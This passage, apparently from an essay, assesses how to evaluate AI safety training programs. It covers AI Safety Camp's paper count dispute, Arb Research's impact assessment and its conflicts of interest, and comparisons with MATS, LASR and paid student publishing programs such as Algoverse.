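A former participant, who had given the camp €5,000, replied that the whole list contained only eight papers. With so few papers, the apparent decline is much less convincing. The camp had six from 2018 to 2021, or 1.5 a year, and two from 2022 to 2023, or one a year. If the underlying rate had stayed at 1.5 a year, the camp would still have had two or fewer papers in a two-year period about 42% of the time.

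Kwa also counted very early. Other camp projects took between eleven months and nearly four years to reach a conference, and the eighth camp was only the year before. The camp's later records list up to seven papers from the eighth and ninth editions combined. Domenic Rosati's team, which reached NeurIPS that December, had only just started work at the time of the argument. Kwa couldn't have known this, and a few papers from well over a hundred people is still a low rate. But his count was too small and too early to show that the camp had got worse.

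The organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, mostly defended the camp on other grounds. Ellen wrote that they didn't try to get participants into selective journals or conferences, so the published papers were the ones that "came out anyway". He added that most groundbreaking AI safety work had not first appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

Ellen's second point is weaker than it sounds. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so few important papers in any part of the field would pass his test. Many influential safety papers later went through peer review, including the camp's own paper on goal misgeneralization.

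In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion copied by AI Safety Camp, Linsefors argued that most of the camp's value lies in training. Many alumni had published work that wasn't on the list because it came from later jobs. She agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average than MATS's, but said this was deliberate. She argued that anyone who thinks only programs like MATS are worth running would have to believe both that only the top talent matters and that MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. Some people had got into MATS after attending the camp, so at least some promising researchers needed a way in with a lower bar.

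I find this a good answer to the comparison with MATS, but it makes the camp harder to evaluate, because an organiser who says the value lies in training can explain away any number of missing papers. Both organisers did name results that would have worried them. Ellen named a fall in the quality-adjusted numbers of papers, grants and jobs at relevant organisations. Linsefors said a lack of very successful alumni would be a major strike against the camp, but she was less sure how many of its successful alumni would have done just as well without it.

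A smaller exchange shows how a focus on output can penalize people for learning. Kwa compared a post that had taken him nine weeks with one by a camp team, which he judged slightly worse and estimated had taken 24 person-weeks. A team member replied that 12 to 15 was more accurate, and that they were beginners who had spent much of that time studying the subject. Kwa's comparison was reasonable if the goal was to produce a post, but it leaves out what the team learned, which is the main product of a program meant to turn beginners into researchers.

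The most damaging criticism was based on the camp's project leads and their plans, not on papers. Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought the leads were markedly weaker than in earlier years, found only a small fraction of the projects exciting, and recommended against funding. One person's judgement of research plans can easily be wrong, but it is available before the camp starts, when a funder has to decide.

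AI Safety Camp ran its tenth edition from January to April 2025 and reports that some projects became papers, while others led to funded research or helped participants move into full-time work.

### Counting researchers instead of papers

The camp's organisers had already paid a consultancy, Arb Research, to find out whether the training worked. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to count the people who became AI safety researchers because of the camp. They looked up the careers of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online, and surveyed people from every camp.

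Holton and Yagudin first looked for people with no publications before the camp and at least one on AI or AI safety afterwards. Papers from the camp project itself, or from later work on it, didn't count. Of the 21 people who qualified, some already had research experience in AI or a related field and might well have published anyway. Excluding them left eight people whose careers had plausibly changed direction. The survey figures varied widely depending on how Holton and Yagudin treated people who hadn't replied.

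| Method | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First AI publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, without those who had research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey replies that called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same four, if it was pivotal for nobody else | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton and Yagudin trusted the 7.9% figure (eight people out of 101) most. They estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants become researchers because of the camp. Sampling error alone gives the 7.9% figure a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. It is also hard to tell who would have entered the field without the camp, since applicants are already interested in AI safety.

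For a camp of 100 people with a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, the estimate is $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. The organisers quoted the middle of this range, $12,000 to $30,000, in their funding appeal. At the survey's lowest rate of 1.6%, the same budgets would give $37,500 to $187,500 per researcher.

Under this method, a participant still needs a publication to count as a researcher, but it has to come from later work. That is a better test of training, because an experienced project lead can't write it for them. However, the method misses anyone who went into engineering, policy or a company that doesn't publish. It also gives the same credit to a minor paper and an important one. Kwa objected in particular to this equal credit, because he thinks a few researchers account for most of the field's progress. In his view, a program should look at the total value of its alumni's research,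 which nobody in the dispute had time to assess.

The conflicts of interest are serious, and Arb disclosed most of them. The camp's organisers paid $10,000 for the assessment and commented on it before publication. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends there. Holton, who led the work, had no connection with the camp, according to Ellen. But he and Yagudin give Leech as an example of a typical researcher the camp produced.

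A commenter on the funding appeal thought that evaluators very rarely criticize a paying client strongly in public, even if they don't expect to be paid again. Ellen agreed that readers should treat the results with caution. The risk of bias is probably greatest in narrowing the 21 people to eight, because someone had to decide whose career had "plausibly" changed. That decision leaves more room for generosity than counting publications does.

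The assessment also can't settle the argument about funding. Habryka complained that the camp had declined after 2021, when it began to rely more heavily on less experienced project leads. Holton and Yagudin chose the fourth to sixth camps partly because their participants had had time to publish, so most of their evidence comes from before the change. Any program that measures long-term careers will have this problem, because its format and staff may change before the results are in.

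MATS couldn't adopt Arb's measure unchanged. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, commented that much of its impact comes from helping people become competent sooner, including many who would have entered the field anyway. Arb's method would not count a fellow who arrives with one publication and leaves able to lead a team. Kidd also thought the assessment had left out an important benefit to mentors, who learn to run research projects.

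### What paid student programs reveal about paper counts

Paid research programs for students show how little we can learn from a large number of papers. In October 2025, Algoverse (2025), a program for high school and university students, announced that NeurIPS had accepted 60 papers by 230 of its students, compared with seven papers the year before. Its list puts every paper under a workshop or workshop topic, and none under the main conference. The list has 63 entries but only 54 different titles, because nine papers appear twice under different headings. Algoverse was still adding to the list, so it may have added the other six later.

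The seven earlier papers also seem to have been outside the main conference. Algoverse (2024) announced six at NeurIPS workshops. The seventh was probably the project described in Algoverse's *Congratulations to our students for their acceptance to NeurIPS High School Track* (2024). That project was one of 20 spotlights chosen from 335 entries, which is an achievement for school students, though they were competing with other school students.

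Algoverse's 60 papers by 230 students come to about 0.26 papers per person. LASR's 2024 cohort, which also had its papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops, produced between 0.25 and 0.33. The similarity is misleading because the Algoverse figure includes only students with an accepted paper, while the LASR estimate includes every fellow. Calculating Algoverse's publication rate would require knowing how many students enrolled. But a reader who saw only the totals, 60 papers for Algoverse and five for LASR, would probably draw the wrong conclusion about which program does better research.

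It also matters which workshop accepted a paper, and when. Arditi and colleagues report that submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The share with a single author rose from 9% to 24% over the same period. The 2026 workshop had room for about 200 posters, so the organisers accepted further papers that met their standard as virtual posters. Workshop acceptance can now mean anything from a virtual poster to a spotlight. A spotlight there is still impressive, and over 90% of spotlight papers had little or no text that the detector flagged.

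The best reporting on paid programs is a 2023 ProPublica investigation, which covered services for high school students but not Algoverse. It found at least 20 online programs serving at least 12,000 students a year, and most families paid between $2,500 and $10,000. The projects lasted 10 to 15 weeks, about as long as a safety fellowship. The services typically urged students to finish and publish a paper regardless of how fruitful the research had been, and almost any paper could find an outlet. Admissions officers could check that a publication existed but often couldn't judge its quality.

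The pressure to publish regardless of the result carries over to safety fellowships. A team that must produce a paper and has found nothing by week ten has a reason to present a weak result as a strong one. It can always post a preprint, so requiring a paper doesn't ensure a good one. Supervisors have to be willing to tell a team that an honest null result is enough.

Families buy a publication to improve their child's chances of admission, so a service that lets projects fail may lose customers. MATS, LASR, Pivotal and Anthropic instead pay their fellows, and MATS turns away most applicants. Mentors in these programs usually put their own names on the papers and have reputations to protect. Employers in AI safety often know the subject and may also know the mentor.

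A program doesn't need to promise publication to get good work out of students. Pioneer Academics, the oldest of the online services for high schoolers, makes no such promise. Oberlin College found that Pioneer students' research far exceeded what the college expects for course credit, though some of this is due to selection, since Pioneer accepts only 37% of applicants.

Donors to safety programs are more like the admissions officers. They have many applications to read and limited time to judge research on unfamiliar subjects, and the appeal already includes a paper count. Even Kwa, who works in the field, counted the camp's papers because he didn't have time to assess what its alumni had gone on to do.
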